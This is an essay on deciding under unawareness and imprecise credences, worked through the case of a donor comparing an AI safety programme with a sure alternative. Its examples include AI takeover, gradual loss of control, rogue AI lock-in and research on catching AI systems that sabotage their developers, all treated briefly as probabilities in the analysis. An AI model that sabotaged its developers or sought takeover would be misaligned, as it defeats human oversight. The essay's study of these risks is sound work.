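Sometimes a discovery also eliminates a possibility. Karni and Vierø, with Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey, give the example of an injured athlete considering a painkiller. He believes the drug gives him an even chance of competing next month, and that otherwise he will be ready next year. Then he discovers it is highly addictive. If he takes it, he certainly won't compete next month, and he may never compete again.

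The generalised rule keeps the ratios among the old states that survive. Here only one survives, the state in which he competes next year whatever he chooses, so there is no ratio to preserve. Taking the drug had looked like the better choice, but now it is never better than abstaining and may be much worse. An analyst who only scaled down the old credences would still be counting on a benefit that no longer exists.

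*Unintended Consequences* models this kind of reversal in people's theories about causes. In one example, a governor in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras. He expected people to hunt them, but some people bred cobras to collect the money, and many of the snakes escaped. In the model, the governor expects a value of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5. His theory had ruled this out, so he can't conditionalise on it. The model therefore gives him a set of fallback beliefs for every observation, including those he considered impossible. These are the beliefs he would come to hold if his theory failed, and he needn't be aware of them beforehand. Here they lead him to cancel the bounty.

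Other mistakes never come to light. The paper describes a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members think the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. They never skip a day, so every sunrise is consistent with their theory. A donor who funds the same safety programme every year, and counts each year without a catastrophe as evidence that it works, is in much the same position. She would learn more from an outcome that should differ if the programme didn't work, such as whether developers changed anything because of its research.

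Frequent revision doesn't guarantee progress either. In another example, an agent can choose left or right. She thinks one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. Whenever she settles on one, she eventually concludes from its record that the other must be better, so she keeps switching forever. Everything she sees is possible under her theories, so nothing prompts her to consider that both options might be equally good.

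### What people do in experiments

In *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues tested whether people follow reverse Bayesianism. They ran two pre-registered experiments, first reported in 2020, to see whether participants' beliefs about the relative likelihood of events they had already considered stayed the same after something unforeseen happened. Under reverse Bayesianism, for instance, someone who thinks red balls are twice as common as blue ones in an urn should still think so after an unexpected green ball appears.

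Becker and colleagues found that participants didn't systematically deviate from the rule. Participants also didn't seem to expect an unknown event when it was reasonably unforeseeable, which fits the other evidence that people give too little probability to "something else".

The version published in 2025 adds a condition. People keep the old ratios when the new situation still contains elements of the old one. But Becker and colleagues report that if the whole process might have changed, people eventually abandon their old model for a completely different one.

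These results describe how people revise their beliefs, which may not be how they should. The unforeseen events in the laboratory also actually happened, whereas a donor usually hears only that something might happen. Still, if people already tend to scale down all their old probabilities, the donor is less likely to forget that step than to forget to ask whether the new possibility is evidence about her old ones.

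### Revising an AI risk estimate

Suppose the donor's table lists three outcomes: a sudden takeover (10%), humans keeping control under strict international rules (30%), and humans keeping control without such rules (60%). A takeover would mean a loss of 1,000,000 units, and the programme removes one thousandth of that outcome's probability, so its expected benefit is still 90 units greater than that of the rival use of the money. Then a colleague describes a gradual loss of control, which the donor thinks would be just as bad as a takeover. She can revise her estimate as follows.

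1. **Place the new possibility.** A gradual loss fits none of her three columns, so she adds a fourth. If she had a catch-all that already allowed for it, she would take the newcomer's credence from there first and might not need to lower the others at all. After thinking about how it could happen, she gives it 10%.

2. **Ask which old credences it bears on.** She asks what she would have written if she had thought of a gradual loss from the start. Her 10% for a sudden takeover came partly from surveys that asked about losing control by any route, so that figure is too high. She sees no reason to change her view of how likely strict rules are if humans keep control.

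3. **Reset those credences.** She lowers a sudden takeover to 6%.

4. **Rescale the rest.** The newcomer and the sudden takeover now have 16% between them, which leaves 84% for the other two columns. She keeps their old ratio of one to two, so they become 28% and 56%. If she had rescaled everything instead, a sudden takeover would have stayed at 9%.

5. **Recompute the difference between the actions.** The programme now removes 0.006 percentage points of sudden-takeover risk. Some of the futures it saves will lose control gradually instead. If they do so as often as other futures without a sudden takeover (10 times in 94), the programme's benefit is about 54 units and its lead is about 44. She also has to ask whether the programme itself affects the chance of a gradual loss, perhaps by making people trust AI systems with more decisions.

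6. **Record whether the sign changed.** She writes down the new possibility, the old lead, the new lead and the assumption behind it.

| Programme's own effect on the chance of a gradual loss | Old lead | New lead | Sign changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 0.005 points | 90 | 94 | No |
| None | 90 | 44 | No |
| Raises it by 0.005 points | 90 | −6 | Yes |

Resetting and rescaling halved the programme's lead but didn't reverse it. The programme falls behind only if it makes a gradual loss slightly more likely, and the donor can't use a rule about credences to find out whether it does. If she doesn't know which row is right, she should record that too, rather than choose the row that lets her keep her decision.

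## Checking whether the options can still be compared

After the donor's latest revision, her programme leads the rival use of the money by 94 units, leads by 44 or trails by 6, depending on how it affects the chance of a gradual loss of control. She doesn't know which. DiGiovanni argues that she couldn't justify the usual approach of giving each possibility a probability and taking the average, and that the same is true whenever someone compares two actions by their total consequences. If he is right, the two uses of the money are incomparable, which means that neither is better and they aren't equally good either.

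### Three premises

The argument dates from 2025. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates it as three premises about impartial altruism, the aim of doing good for everyone affected, however distant they are in space or time:

1. The normative premise: a comparison of consequences justifies preferring an action only if we have reason to expect that idealised versions of ourselves, able to add up everything that might follow from each action, would give that one the higher expected value.
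2. The conceptual premise: if we understand the possible consequences too coarsely, we have no reason to expect one action's idealised total to be higher than the other's, or lower, or equal.
3. The empirical premise: we understand the consequences of any two actions that coarsely, at least partly because of unawareness.

He concludes that impartial altruism doesn't justify preferring any action over any other. But he doesn't think that nothing we do matters, because we still have other reasons to act.

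The normative premise doesn't require the donor to know what her idealised self would say. If she has exactly as much reason to think the idealised total would favour the programme by 100 units as to think it would favour the rival by 100, and likewise for every other figure, she can expect a difference of zero, which would make the two options equally good. DiGiovanni claims that the donor's evidence doesn't support even an expected difference of zero.

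### Beliefs without a single number

Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can justify a credence of 0.5 in heads. But someone about to toss a drawing pin for the first time may have no reason to choose 0.4 rather than 0.6 as her credence that it will land point up. She can represent her belief by a set of probability distributions, one for each figure that seems equally defensible. Philosophers call these imprecise credences. On DiGiovanni's view, the set reflects evidence that doesn't determine a single number, and it doesn't imply that she would find a correct one if she thought for longer.

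Deciding which distributions belong in the set is hard. Robert Jones asked about this in an online question session (Tremlett and DiGiovanni 2026, *AMA*). DiGiovanni answered that nobody has a complete standard for setting credences, precise or imprecise. His rule of thumb is to proceed as a precise reasoner would, but to include all the candidates whenever choosing among them seems arbitrary.

Jones tested this on an example from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn holds coins that are black on one side and grey on the other, and for every coin biased towards grey there is another equally biased towards black. A coin drawn at random could have almost any bias, but the credence that it will land grey should be exactly 0.5 because the possibilities are symmetrical. Jones asked why the catch-all shouldn't be treated the same way. DiGiovanni replied that we can have general reasons to think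 the unlisted possibilities are asymmetrical, such as bias in which ones people notice, even if we can't name any of them. That seems right, but it doesn't tell the donor how wide her set should be, since a mild bias might spread her estimates by 5 units and a severe one by 500.

New information can also make the range of an imprecise credence wider. A contributor to the discussion thread *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) mentions this strange effect, called dilation. Suppose the donor's credence that the programme helps is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and someone tosses a fair coin out of her sight. Her credence in heads is 0.5. A reliable witness then tells her that either the coin landed heads and the programme helps, or it landed tails and the programme doesn't. Her credence in heads must now match her credence that the programme helps, so it widens from 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9.

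### From coarse hypotheses to a set of expected values

DiGiovanni combines imprecise credences with a catch-all in what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value. DiGiovanni calculates it in four steps:

1. List hypotheses that don't overlap, such as "misaligned AI takes over", and add a catch-all for everything else.
2. Divide each hypothesis into finer versions. The AI might turn everything it can reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. These are still rough sketches of worlds that nobody could describe in full.
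3. Give each version a value, and collect the probability distributions over the versions that seem equally defensible. One might give the paperclips 0.8 and the 1% share 0.2, and another might reverse those figures.
4. Calculate the action's expected value under each distribution. The result is a set of numbers instead of one.

Suppose the donor values the paperclip future at −1,000,000 and the other at −900,000. A takeover is then worth −980,000 or −920,000 on average, depending on the distribution, and the programme's lead in the futures she has considered is 88 or 82. She gives the catch-all a probability of 20%. She can't decide whether the two options do equally well in those futures or the programme does 600 units worse there, so she includes both. Her set contains four leads:

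| | Equal in the unlisted futures | 600 units behind in the unlisted futures |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover worth −980,000 | 70 | −50 |
| Takeover worth −920,000 | 66 | −54 |

DiGiovanni counts one action as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. He compares this to a rule called maximality. The programme has the higher expected value under two distributions and the lower under two, so it and the rival are incomparable. The catch-all changes the sign of the difference between them. Her uncertainty about what a takeover would be like hardly matters here, since it moves that difference by only about 4 units.

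The rule compares actions one distribution at a time, so one action can be better than another even when their ranges overlap. A version of the programme that spent 5 units on a launch party but was otherwise identical would have leads from −59 to 65, which overlaps almost completely with the original's range. The original is still better, because it is 5 units ahead under every distribution. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this point in the discussion thread, against a commenter who had treated overlapping ranges as enough to make actions incomparable.

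The party's case also shows that incomparable options are not the same as equally good ones. If the original programme were as good as the rival, wasting 5 units would make it worse than the rival. But the wasteful version is not worse, because it still does better than the rival under two of the four distributions.

DiGiovanni points out that an action can be definitely better than inaction and still be incomparable with one that isn't. So the donor can't conclude that the sure 10 is better than the programme just because only the sure 10 is certainly better than doing nothing. Under two of the donor's distributions, the programme beats the sure 10 by more than 60 units.

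### A worked case about AI control

DiGiovanni applies the method to research on AI control. He sorts futures by whose values become locked in, and assumes that the research changes only how likely each kind is. He calculates the net effect by multiplying each change in probability by the value of that kind of future and adding the results. The changes in probability must add up to zero, since the probabilities always total one.

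| Whose values are locked in | Change in probability | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 |

The research looks worthwhile. But if a future shaped by benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, the second product falls to +0.0020 and the total to −0.0122. The research then does net harm, even though it still makes a rogue AI less likely by two percentage points, as its designers hoped.

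DiGiovanni uses this pair to ask whether benevolent humans would do better than rogue AIs. But the total can be negative even when the human future is better, because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans and most of the rest goes to "other", which is worth nothing in this example. The total is zero when the human future is worth 1.42, about twice as much as the AI one. When the human future is worth 1.0, it is still clearly better than the AI one, but the total is −0.0042.

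His remaining examples vary the effects of the research instead. In one pair, the research either lowers or raises the probability of rogue AI by 0.005, and the total is +0.0005 or −0.0045 respectively. In the other pair, it lowers that probability by 0.002 both times. The total is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, and −0.0003 if they get only a fifth of it and the rest goes to "other", which has a negative value here.

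He says that the exact numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and that this is the point. Invented numbers can show that a particular set of ranges leaves open whether the total is positive or negative, but not that control research does harm or has a serious chance of doing harm. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to defend narrower ranges, and anyone who relies on it has to explain why narrower ranges can't be defended. With the changes in the table, for instance, a good argument that benevolent humans would produce a future worth at least 1.5 would be enough to keep the total positive.

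The model also lets each value vary independently, which DiGiovanni describes as a simplification. Some reasons for doubting that humans would create much value in space also apply to AIs, so a value of 0.7 for one and 0.2 for the other may not be a reasonable combination. Suppose the donor has no idea what a rogue AI's future would be worth, but thinks a benevolent human future would be worth three times as much. With the same changes in probability, the total is positive whenever the AI future is worth more than 0.02. She can therefore be extremely unsure about both values and still know which action is better, provided she knows enough about their ratio.

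### Whether the target is worth hitting

DiGiovanni credits Anni Leskelä with distinguishing two kinds of robustness, both of which an argument for a project like this must establish. A project has outcome robustness if pushing its target in the intended direction would be good overall. It has implementation robustness if it does push the target that way, without side effects bad enough to outweigh the gain. In the table, the value of a benevolent human future bears on outcome robustness, and whether the research makes rogue AI less likely bears on implementation robustness. People who have carefully established one kind can easily overlook the other.

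The donor can get outcome robustness almost by definition, because preventing an "AI catastrophe" is good if the term means extinction or something comparably bad. But nobody has measured how her programme affects the probability of "something comparably bad". At best, she might know that its methods catch AI systems that try to sabotage their developers' work. If she makes catching them her goal, she has better evidence that the programme can achieve it, but her argument still has a gap, because she then has to argue that leaving fewer of them undetected would make the future better.

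Much of DiGiovanni's doubt about outcomes concerns the very distant future, including what might happen if civilisations from Earth met others in space. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive can set that aside, because a takeover that killed them would be terrible whatever happened afterwards. She still needs implementation robustness, because control research could lead to the deaths of the people it was supposed to protect if it made companies complacent.

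### Have new considerations really reversed verdicts?

The empirical premise needs evidence that what we are missing could reverse a comparison between options. DiGiovanni thinks we can trust intuitive judgements where we understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases. He thinks neither condition holds when we judge total consequences. He points to a history of people confidently trying to do good on a large scale and then discovering considerations that pointed the other way, and he infers that there are probably more to discover.

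In the question session, Ben West challenged this history by asking for the clearest example of people who had a narrow range of estimates on one side of zero, noticed something new, and ended up with a narrow range on the other side. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to eat less beef. These may have looked clearly good to people who care about animals until they realised that many diners would switch to smaller animals, so more animals would suffer for the same amount of meat.

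West replied that the writer Brian Tomasik had discussed the problem by 2007. West made a similar point about the possibility that early warnings of AI destroying humanity may have attracted people to the technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" for this kind of risk in 2011, and West recalls someone arguing in 2015 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, was doing net harm for that reason. To West, these look like known risks that people misjudged. DiGiovanni answered that people had been only coarsely aware of them. They knew roughly what might go wrong, but gave it too little weight because they hadn't thought through how it would happen.

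He also rejects West's standard as too strict, because moving from a wide range centred above zero to one centred below it is also some evidence that someone's first verdict depended on arbitrary choices. This is reasonable, but it also counts many ordinary changes of mind as evidence of arbitrariness. For example, a donor may lower her estimate from 10 to −10 after reading a careful study without learning anything about unawareness.

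*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) offers another explanation for such reversals. West already had the relevant facts but hadn't done the computation that combines them. Similarly, the French doctors in Panama knew about both the bowls of water and the fever. On this account, a new argument gives people the result of a computation they hadn't done. That makes unawareness less mysterious but perhaps no less dangerous, because a computation nobody has done could still show that an option has negative expected value.

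West also reports that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, used to talk often about undiscovered causes and crucial considerations. Now they mostly refine ideas already familiar in 2016. This might mean that few big surprises are left, but West allows that people may just have searched badly. Another participant, Mal Graham, thought the movement was too young to look to for evidence. She suggested going back a thousand years, to alchemists who invented gunpowder while looking for eternal life and couldn't have foreseen modern war. West finds such examples less compelling than they first appear, because research on the persistence of historical events tends to find weaker effects than people imagine.

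Even an agreed record of reversals wouldn't establish incomparability by itself. Suppose the donor thinks there is a probability *s* that the next discovery will turn her lead of 90 into a deficit of 90. Her average lead is then:

90 × (1 − 2*s*)

If *s* is 30%, the programme still leads by 36. It falls behind only if a reversal is more likely than not, and then she should prefer the rival. A known rate of reversal can therefore weaken or overturn the verdict, but she can still compare the options. DiGiovanni's argument requires the rate to be so unclear that it could fall on either side of a half, or the size of the reversals to be similarly unclear. If *s* could be anything from 30% to 60%, the lead runs from 36 to −18. A handful of disputed cases can't establish the rate, which supports his argument, but they give little reason to think it is close to a half.

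DiGiovanni doesn't think our ignorance is necessarily permanent. He told West that we are ignorant mostly because we don't yet have good enough theories. He guessed that we are slowly becoming less clueless, partly because living through rapid progress in AI helps us see what will shape the far future. But he doubts that skill at forecasting the next few years, however good, would carry over to predicting total consequences.

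### Whether a best guess is good enough

In the summer of 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays, and that the judges, who included DiGiovanni, saw some promise in the winners but hadn't significantly changed their minds. Several of the strongest objections target the conceptual premise.

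Greaves and MacAskill think that unawareness poses no more of a problem for precise expected values than ordinary uncertainty does, since people can make trade-offs under both. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty we can say exactly what we are trading off. A gambler knows what she gets if the coin lands heads, while nobody can describe "misaligned AI takes over" in enough detail to give it one value. But the difference is one of degree, since a patient deciding on an operation also treats "survives for ten years" as a single outcome, although it covers countless different lives. DiGiovanni's argument depends on that difference being very large, as he thinks it is.

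Some critics say that reluctance to name a number is just discomfort. He answers that picking a number isn't difficult, but that nothing supports that number over many others.

A more modest defence of best guesses is that they only have to beat chance. Suppose the donor correctly judges which option is better 51% of the time, gaining 90 units when she is right and losing 90 when she is wrong. Following her judgement gains 1.8 units on average, and she doesn't need a precise model of the future. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has direct evidence of this success rate, because nobody observes total consequences. Good short-term forecasting is weak evidence that the rate is above 50%, and bias in what people notice is some evidence that it is below. If the rate could be anything between 45% and 60%, the average result of following her judgement could range from a loss of 9 units to a gain of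 18.

An adviser who hears mostly one side's considerations could easily do worse than a coin toss on questions where the other side is right, although it takes a strong argument to show that careful thought might do that badly.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects to the rule that one action must win under every distribution. A single dissenter among thousands can turn "better" into "incomparable", which seems too abrupt. Vinding suggests measuring how strongly the estimates favour an action. One version takes the midpoint of each action's range of expected values, along with its half-width, the distance from the midpoint to either end:

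degree of preference for *A* over *B* = (midpoint of *A* − midpoint of *B*) ÷ (half-width of *A* + half-width of *B*)

The donor in the earlier example could say only that the programme's chance of causing a catastrophe lies between 0.00002 and 0.0002. If its chance of averting one is 0.0001, the programme is worth between −100 and 80 units, a range with a midpoint of −10 and a half-width of 90. The rival is worth exactly 10, so her degree of preference for the programme is (−10 − 10) ÷ 90, or about −0.22, which is a mild preference for the rival. If she lowers the upper limit to 0.00014, the programme's range runs from −40 to 80 and the degree becomes about +0.17, a mild preference for the programme.

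This illustrates the main worry of Jesse Clifton, another judge, that the boundaries of such a range are hopelessly fuzzy in practice. DiGiovanni also says that the degree would be so vague that the same problems would return. Andreas Mogensen, the third judge, doubted whether "is *A* at least as good as *B*?" has an answer that comes in degrees. But Vinding's complaint about dissenters still seems fair. If 999 out of 1,000 defensible distributions favour the programme, the donor has learned something that calling the options "incomparable" would hide, even if she can't count real distributions so precisely.

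In an argument that won first prize, Thornley accepts the rule but disputes that it leaves no option better than any other. A donor might, for example, be choosing between two safety programmes and a third project worth a sure 40 units. One programme is worth 100 if powerful AI arrives soon, the other is worth 100 if it arrives late, and each is worth nothing otherwise. The donor's credence that AI will arrive soon spans 0.2 to 0.8, so each programme is worth somewhere between 20 and 80, and neither is comparable with the sure 40. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the programmes is worth 50 at every probability in that range, so the coin toss is definitely better than the sure 40.

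It is unclear whether anyone can use this in real life. Thornley proposed comparing an action with its neighbours, such as a $5 donation with donations of $4.99 and $5.01. He argued that if reflection could never lead someone to prefer the $5 donation to both of the others, some gamble must be better than it. A commenter pointed out that an action can fail to be strictly better than its neighbours without being worse than they are, and Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. Clifton also doubts that a reasonable person must prefer the gamble, because once the coin has landed, that person holds a programme they have no reason to prefer to the sure 40.

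### Where the paralysis would stop

Richard Ngo objects that everyday decisions have the same features. We can't model all the consequences of running a business or choosing a job, and are unaware of many of them, yet we don't suspend judgement. DiGiovanni agrees that the features are the same, but thinks they matter only once a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He believes this usually doesn't happen in decisions about local goals, but does in decisions about total welfare.

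In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a story about a railway line, Buhler (2026) asks where exactly the threshold lies. Each station is a less certain choice than the one before. At the first, someone can refrain from pressing a button guaranteed to wipe out humanity. At the next, she can stop a superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity. Much further on, she can try to persuade the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously.

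Even stopping the AI could conceivably backfire, because people who survived its attack might be better prepared for the next one. Buhler compares this to putting out every small forest fire, which can make later fires worse. The chance of backfiring hardly matters when the attacker is superintelligent and will almost certainly succeed, but it matters more as the threat becomes more survivable and the action less direct. Buhler doesn't claim to have found a real choice where the options can still be compared, but asks why there couldn't be one.

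One commenter replied that the early stations assume their answer. The consequence of pressing a button is known if the button is guaranteed to cause extinction, but not if it is merely labelled that way. This is a fair point, and it means the donor needs a mechanism secure enough to replace the guarantee.

Other critics offered real choices as counterexamples. One participant in the discussion thread compared giving 10% of his income to people in extreme poverty with taking a nice holiday, and thought no plausible distribution could make the holiday better for the world. Buhler answered that the recipients might eat more farmed animals, or that a slightly larger population might speed up technological progress and so increase the risk from AI. The participant found neither likely enough to matter.

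DiGiovanni was asked whether he had ever taken an action that was justifiably better than another under his argument, and he replied, "I think no." The examples in the question included not kicking a puppy. He would still say that, all things considered, we shouldn't kick it. His claim is only about the sum of an act's consequences, so the horror of the act isn't evidence against the claim.

DiGiovanni applies his argument consistently, which makes it hard to use selectively. It doesn't favour the donor's sure 10 over the safety programme, because real charities have unlisted effects too. A critic who thinks AI safety money should go to bednets because their total effects are clearer has to reject his conclusion for bednets and explain why it holds for AI.

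### Whether the total is the right standard

An impartial person may not need to estimate the total if nobody can. Aitchison (2026), in *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, objects that DiGiovanni's idealised self is poorly defined, because it is unclear whether it knows every fact or only what we know. Even if it knew every fact about human happiness and the pain of fish, it might find no common scale for adding the two. Aitchison would instead begin with reasons supported by evidence. A £1,000 donation to an anti-malaria charity has a modest cost to the giver and a well-supported chance of saving a child. Its effects on farmed animals might be large, but nobody can say how large. Those effects limit our confidence in an overall verdict, but they don't cancel the reason to save the child.

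A commenter showed that the conclusion depends on how those affected are grouped. Aitchison treats the children as one group and all animals as another, and sets the animals aside because the overall effect on them is unclear. Someone could instead group the particular animals that the surviving children will eat. Those animals will clearly suffer, while the effect on everyone else, including the children, is unclear, so the same reasoning then counts against the donation.

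In *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, Kokko (2026) proposes that we base our decisions on all the consequences we can estimate at least roughly. The rest lie beyond a horizon, and they can't guide a choice any more than events we can't affect can. According to Kokko, this isn't a bias towards the near and familiar, because we would count the other consequences if we could.

The test may well answer the objection about grouping, at least where people agree on what they can estimate. It gives less support to the donor's programme, because if the programme's effect on the chance of catastrophe is beyond the horizon, she should ignore that effect and choose the sure 10. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about objections in general. Someone who rejects his normative premise by setting aside whatever she is clueless about should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. If she instead rejects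 the conceptual premise, and thinks we must form a best guess about everything, she should take even the strangest long-run considerations into account. Only the second response allows an expected-value argument about the whole future.

### What Greaves and MacAskill would have to deny

Greaves and MacAskill accept that credences may be imprecise, but deny that any plausible imprecision undermines their argument. They don't think a reasonable set of probability distributions contains even one on which AI safety work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation.

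Even their lowest estimate of the size of the future gives 100 lives per $100, so more pessimistic inputs would have to shrink the benefit 100,000-fold to bring it down to 0.001. A probability distribution can reach 0.001 much more easily if it implies that the work is almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. If it implies that the work raises the risk by as much as they expect the work to lower it, the figure is −100 lives per $100.

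Their denial therefore depends mostly on the claim that, under every reasonable probability distribution, AI safety work is at least slightly more likely to help than to harm. People design this work to reduce risk, which supports the claim. DiGiovanni's examples of how the work could backfire count against it, though none includes evidence that the harm is as likely as the benefit.

The donor's own programme has to meet a stricter test, because it must also beat the sure 10. She needs grounds for excluding every distribution on which the programme's chance of causing a catastrophe comes within 0.00001 of its chance of averting one. Those grounds have to come from what the programme does and what has happened to similar programmes.

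## Choosing when the options cannot be compared

Suppose the donor can't rule out every distribution on which her programme does worse than the sure 10. She still has to decide what to do with the money, and leaving it in the bank is one of her choices. In the earlier example, the programme does better than the sure 10 by 70 or 66 units under two of her four distributions and worse by 50 or 54 under the other two. She could decide in several ways, which lead to different choices mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the possibilities she hasn't listed.

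### Permitting every option that isn't beaten

Maximality permits any option unless another available option does better under every distribution. So the donor may fund the programme or take the sure 10, since neither does better than the other under all four of her distributions. The rule adds no assumption about the unlisted possibilities.

She might hope that some small extra reason would tip the balance. Suppose other donors offer to add to whatever she gives the rival:

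| Extra value of the rival | Programme's lead under the four distributions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70, 66, −50, −54 |
| 5 | 65, 61, −55, −59 |
| 60 | 10, 6, −110, −114 |
| 71 | −1, −5, −121, −125 |

If the two options had been exactly equal, one extra unit would have settled the choice. Here the rival needs more than 70 extra units to win under every distribution, and the programme would need more than 54. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The donor therefore can't treat the unclear long-run effects as a tie and let whatever weak evidence she has break it.

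The obvious objection to maximality is that it permits too much. Thornley would have the decision-maker choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one distribution, but her programme and the rival both pass that test. Clifton, in comments that Aldred and Tremlett report, calls this a very thin form of support. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best option under one distribution but terrible under another, where the best option is to leave and campaign for a pause. He wouldn't let such thin support override other moral views.

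In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) still think maximality is the right rule for someone who judges options only by whether one is better than another, because a stricter rule would forbid her from choosing an option even though nothing available is better. But they ask whether she should judge options that way at all.

### Setting aside the effects nobody can assess

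Their alternative, bracketing, is to ignore the effects one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. Their example is a choice between a charity that hands out bednets and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. The bednets are worth 10 units to a child they save, and a wish is worth 1. Saving lives might also increase the population and deplete resources, which would make the outcome for future people worth −100 instead of 50. The probability of depletion is 30% if the money goes to wishes, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if it goes to bednets. The total value is then 6 for the wishes and between −60 and 15 for the bednets. Because 6 falls within that range, the two options are incomparable. Under bracketing, one ignores the effects on future people and chooses the bednets, which are worth 10 compared with 1 for the wishes.

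Suppose the donor's sure 10 goes to people alive now, and the programme's effects all fall on later generations. Bracketing leaves 10 for the rival and 0 for the programme, so she should choose the rival. This assumes that effects she can't assess give her no reason either way, not that the programme's unlisted effects cancel out. Kollin and colleagues allow that the result may concern only what to choose, not which option is better.

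They develop two versions. Bottom-up bracketing considers each person separately, drops everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the others. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear when their gains and losses are added together, and gives a verdict if those groups don't disagree. Here is a case where the two come apart, in which nobody has any idea how likely a certain event is:

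| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, event doesn't happen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, event doesn't happen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

It is unclear which option is better for person 2 and which is better for person 3. Bottom-up bracketing ignores them both and picks A because it is better for person 1, even though B has the higher total whatever happens. Top-down bracketing picks B because B is clearly better for all three people taken together. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for that reason.

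An essay that shared second prize in the competition defends the bottom-up version. It argues that only person 1 has a clear complaint about either option, and that this complaint shouldn't be overridden for the sake of a total. DiGiovanni says this argument moved him towards the bottom-up version. Mogensen was less convinced, because the answer may depend on how we describe people. In the table, "whoever would get 20 under B" gets nothing under A, so that person has a clear complaint about A. If we describe people this way, bottom-up bracketing picks B as well.

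The same difficulty came up when a commenter regrouped the children and animals affected by a malaria donation. Kollin and colleagues partly avoid it by fixing in advance what is to be grouped. They suggest that regions of space and time may work better than people, since our actions change who will be born. But this doesn't guarantee a verdict. Suppose the programme certainly gains 50 units of value for one future region and certainly loses between 20 and 100 for another, while the rival gains 10 for people now. The present and the first region together favour the programme by 40 units, while the present and the second region together clearly favour the rival. These are the largest groups with a clear winner, because adding the missing region to either makes the comparison unclear. Since they disagree, top-down bracketing gives no answer. Bottom-up bracketing gives none either, because it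 keeps all three groups and their combined result is unclear. Aldred and Tremlett quote DiGiovanni's worry that real choices look like this, with even a bednet donation good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

Kollin and colleagues expect bracketing to generally favour near-term work, because distant effects are usually harder to assess. That seems right for a donor who can treat the far future as a single block. If she must divide it into parts, she needs some reason to think that the programme doesn't clearly help any large part.

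### Aiming at events that would fix the long-run course

A defender of the programme can reply that some distant effects are easier to predict than others. If an AI takeover would permanently settle the course of civilisation, the donor only has to affect one event that may happen soon and know which way she wants it to go, without forecasting the next million years. Under this approach, she should fund the programme, on the assumption that the unlisted possibilities have little influence on how the event turns out or how good the world would be afterwards.

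Kollin and colleagues doubt the first part even if the second is true. They cite Simon Friederich's examples of how attempts to prevent catastrophes could make them more likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, research on new pathogens might help someone build a weapon, and publicity about catastrophic risks might give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

DiGiovanni thinks both parts fail, because we can't control our influence on such events precisely and have only a coarse picture of what would follow them. The two problems can combine even when the programme mostly does what it should. Suppose it moves 0.01 percentage points of probability from an AI takeover to a good human future, and another 0.001 points from a takeover to a permanent dictatorship. The donor is sure that the good future is better than a takeover and the dictatorship worse, but not by how much:

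| | Good future better by | Dictatorship worse by | Programme's lead over the sure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable values | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 89 |
| Least favourable values | 50,000 | 2,000,000 | −25 |

She knows how the three outcomes rank, and the programme is ten times as likely to bring about the good one as the bad one, but she can't say whether it is better than the rival.

With this approach, she at least knows what to find out. If she had a good argument that the human future would be more than 300,000 units better than a takeover, the programme would rank first under every combination in these ranges. A near-term event is also easier to study than one centuries away, because she can test the programme's methods on current AI systems. But she would still need to estimate the small probability of a dictatorship, which her programme's research may never have covered.

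### Leaving the decision to better-informed people

The donor could save the money, or pay for research, and let someone who knows more decide. Suppose the programme's lead over the sure 10 is either 70 or −50, and a study would reveal which. Her probability that it is 70 could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If she waits for the study and then picks the better option, her expected gain is between 14 and 56 units over taking the sure 10 now, and between 10 and 40 over funding the programme now. Waiting is therefore better than either choice for every probability in that range, provided that it loses less than 10 units.

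This looks like a way out of the deadlock, and several people recommend something like it. Vinding, who proposed measuring how strongly the estimates favour an action, thinks research and flexible resources might score well on his measure. A more ambitious version is to gain influence for people who share the donor's values, so that they can act on what they discover.

However, the calculation assumes that the study gets the right answer, that she can still act on it, and that waiting has no important side effects. If the delay raised the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, she would lose 10 units and waiting would no longer be clearly better than funding the programme. If Christiano is right that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, a slow study might come too late. DiGiovanni thinks building capacity faces much the same problems as aiming at lock-in, since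 it also affects the future in ways nobody has listed. Other people might copy the donor and save money that urgent work needs. A group that gains influence over AI companies might use it well or speed up a race between them.

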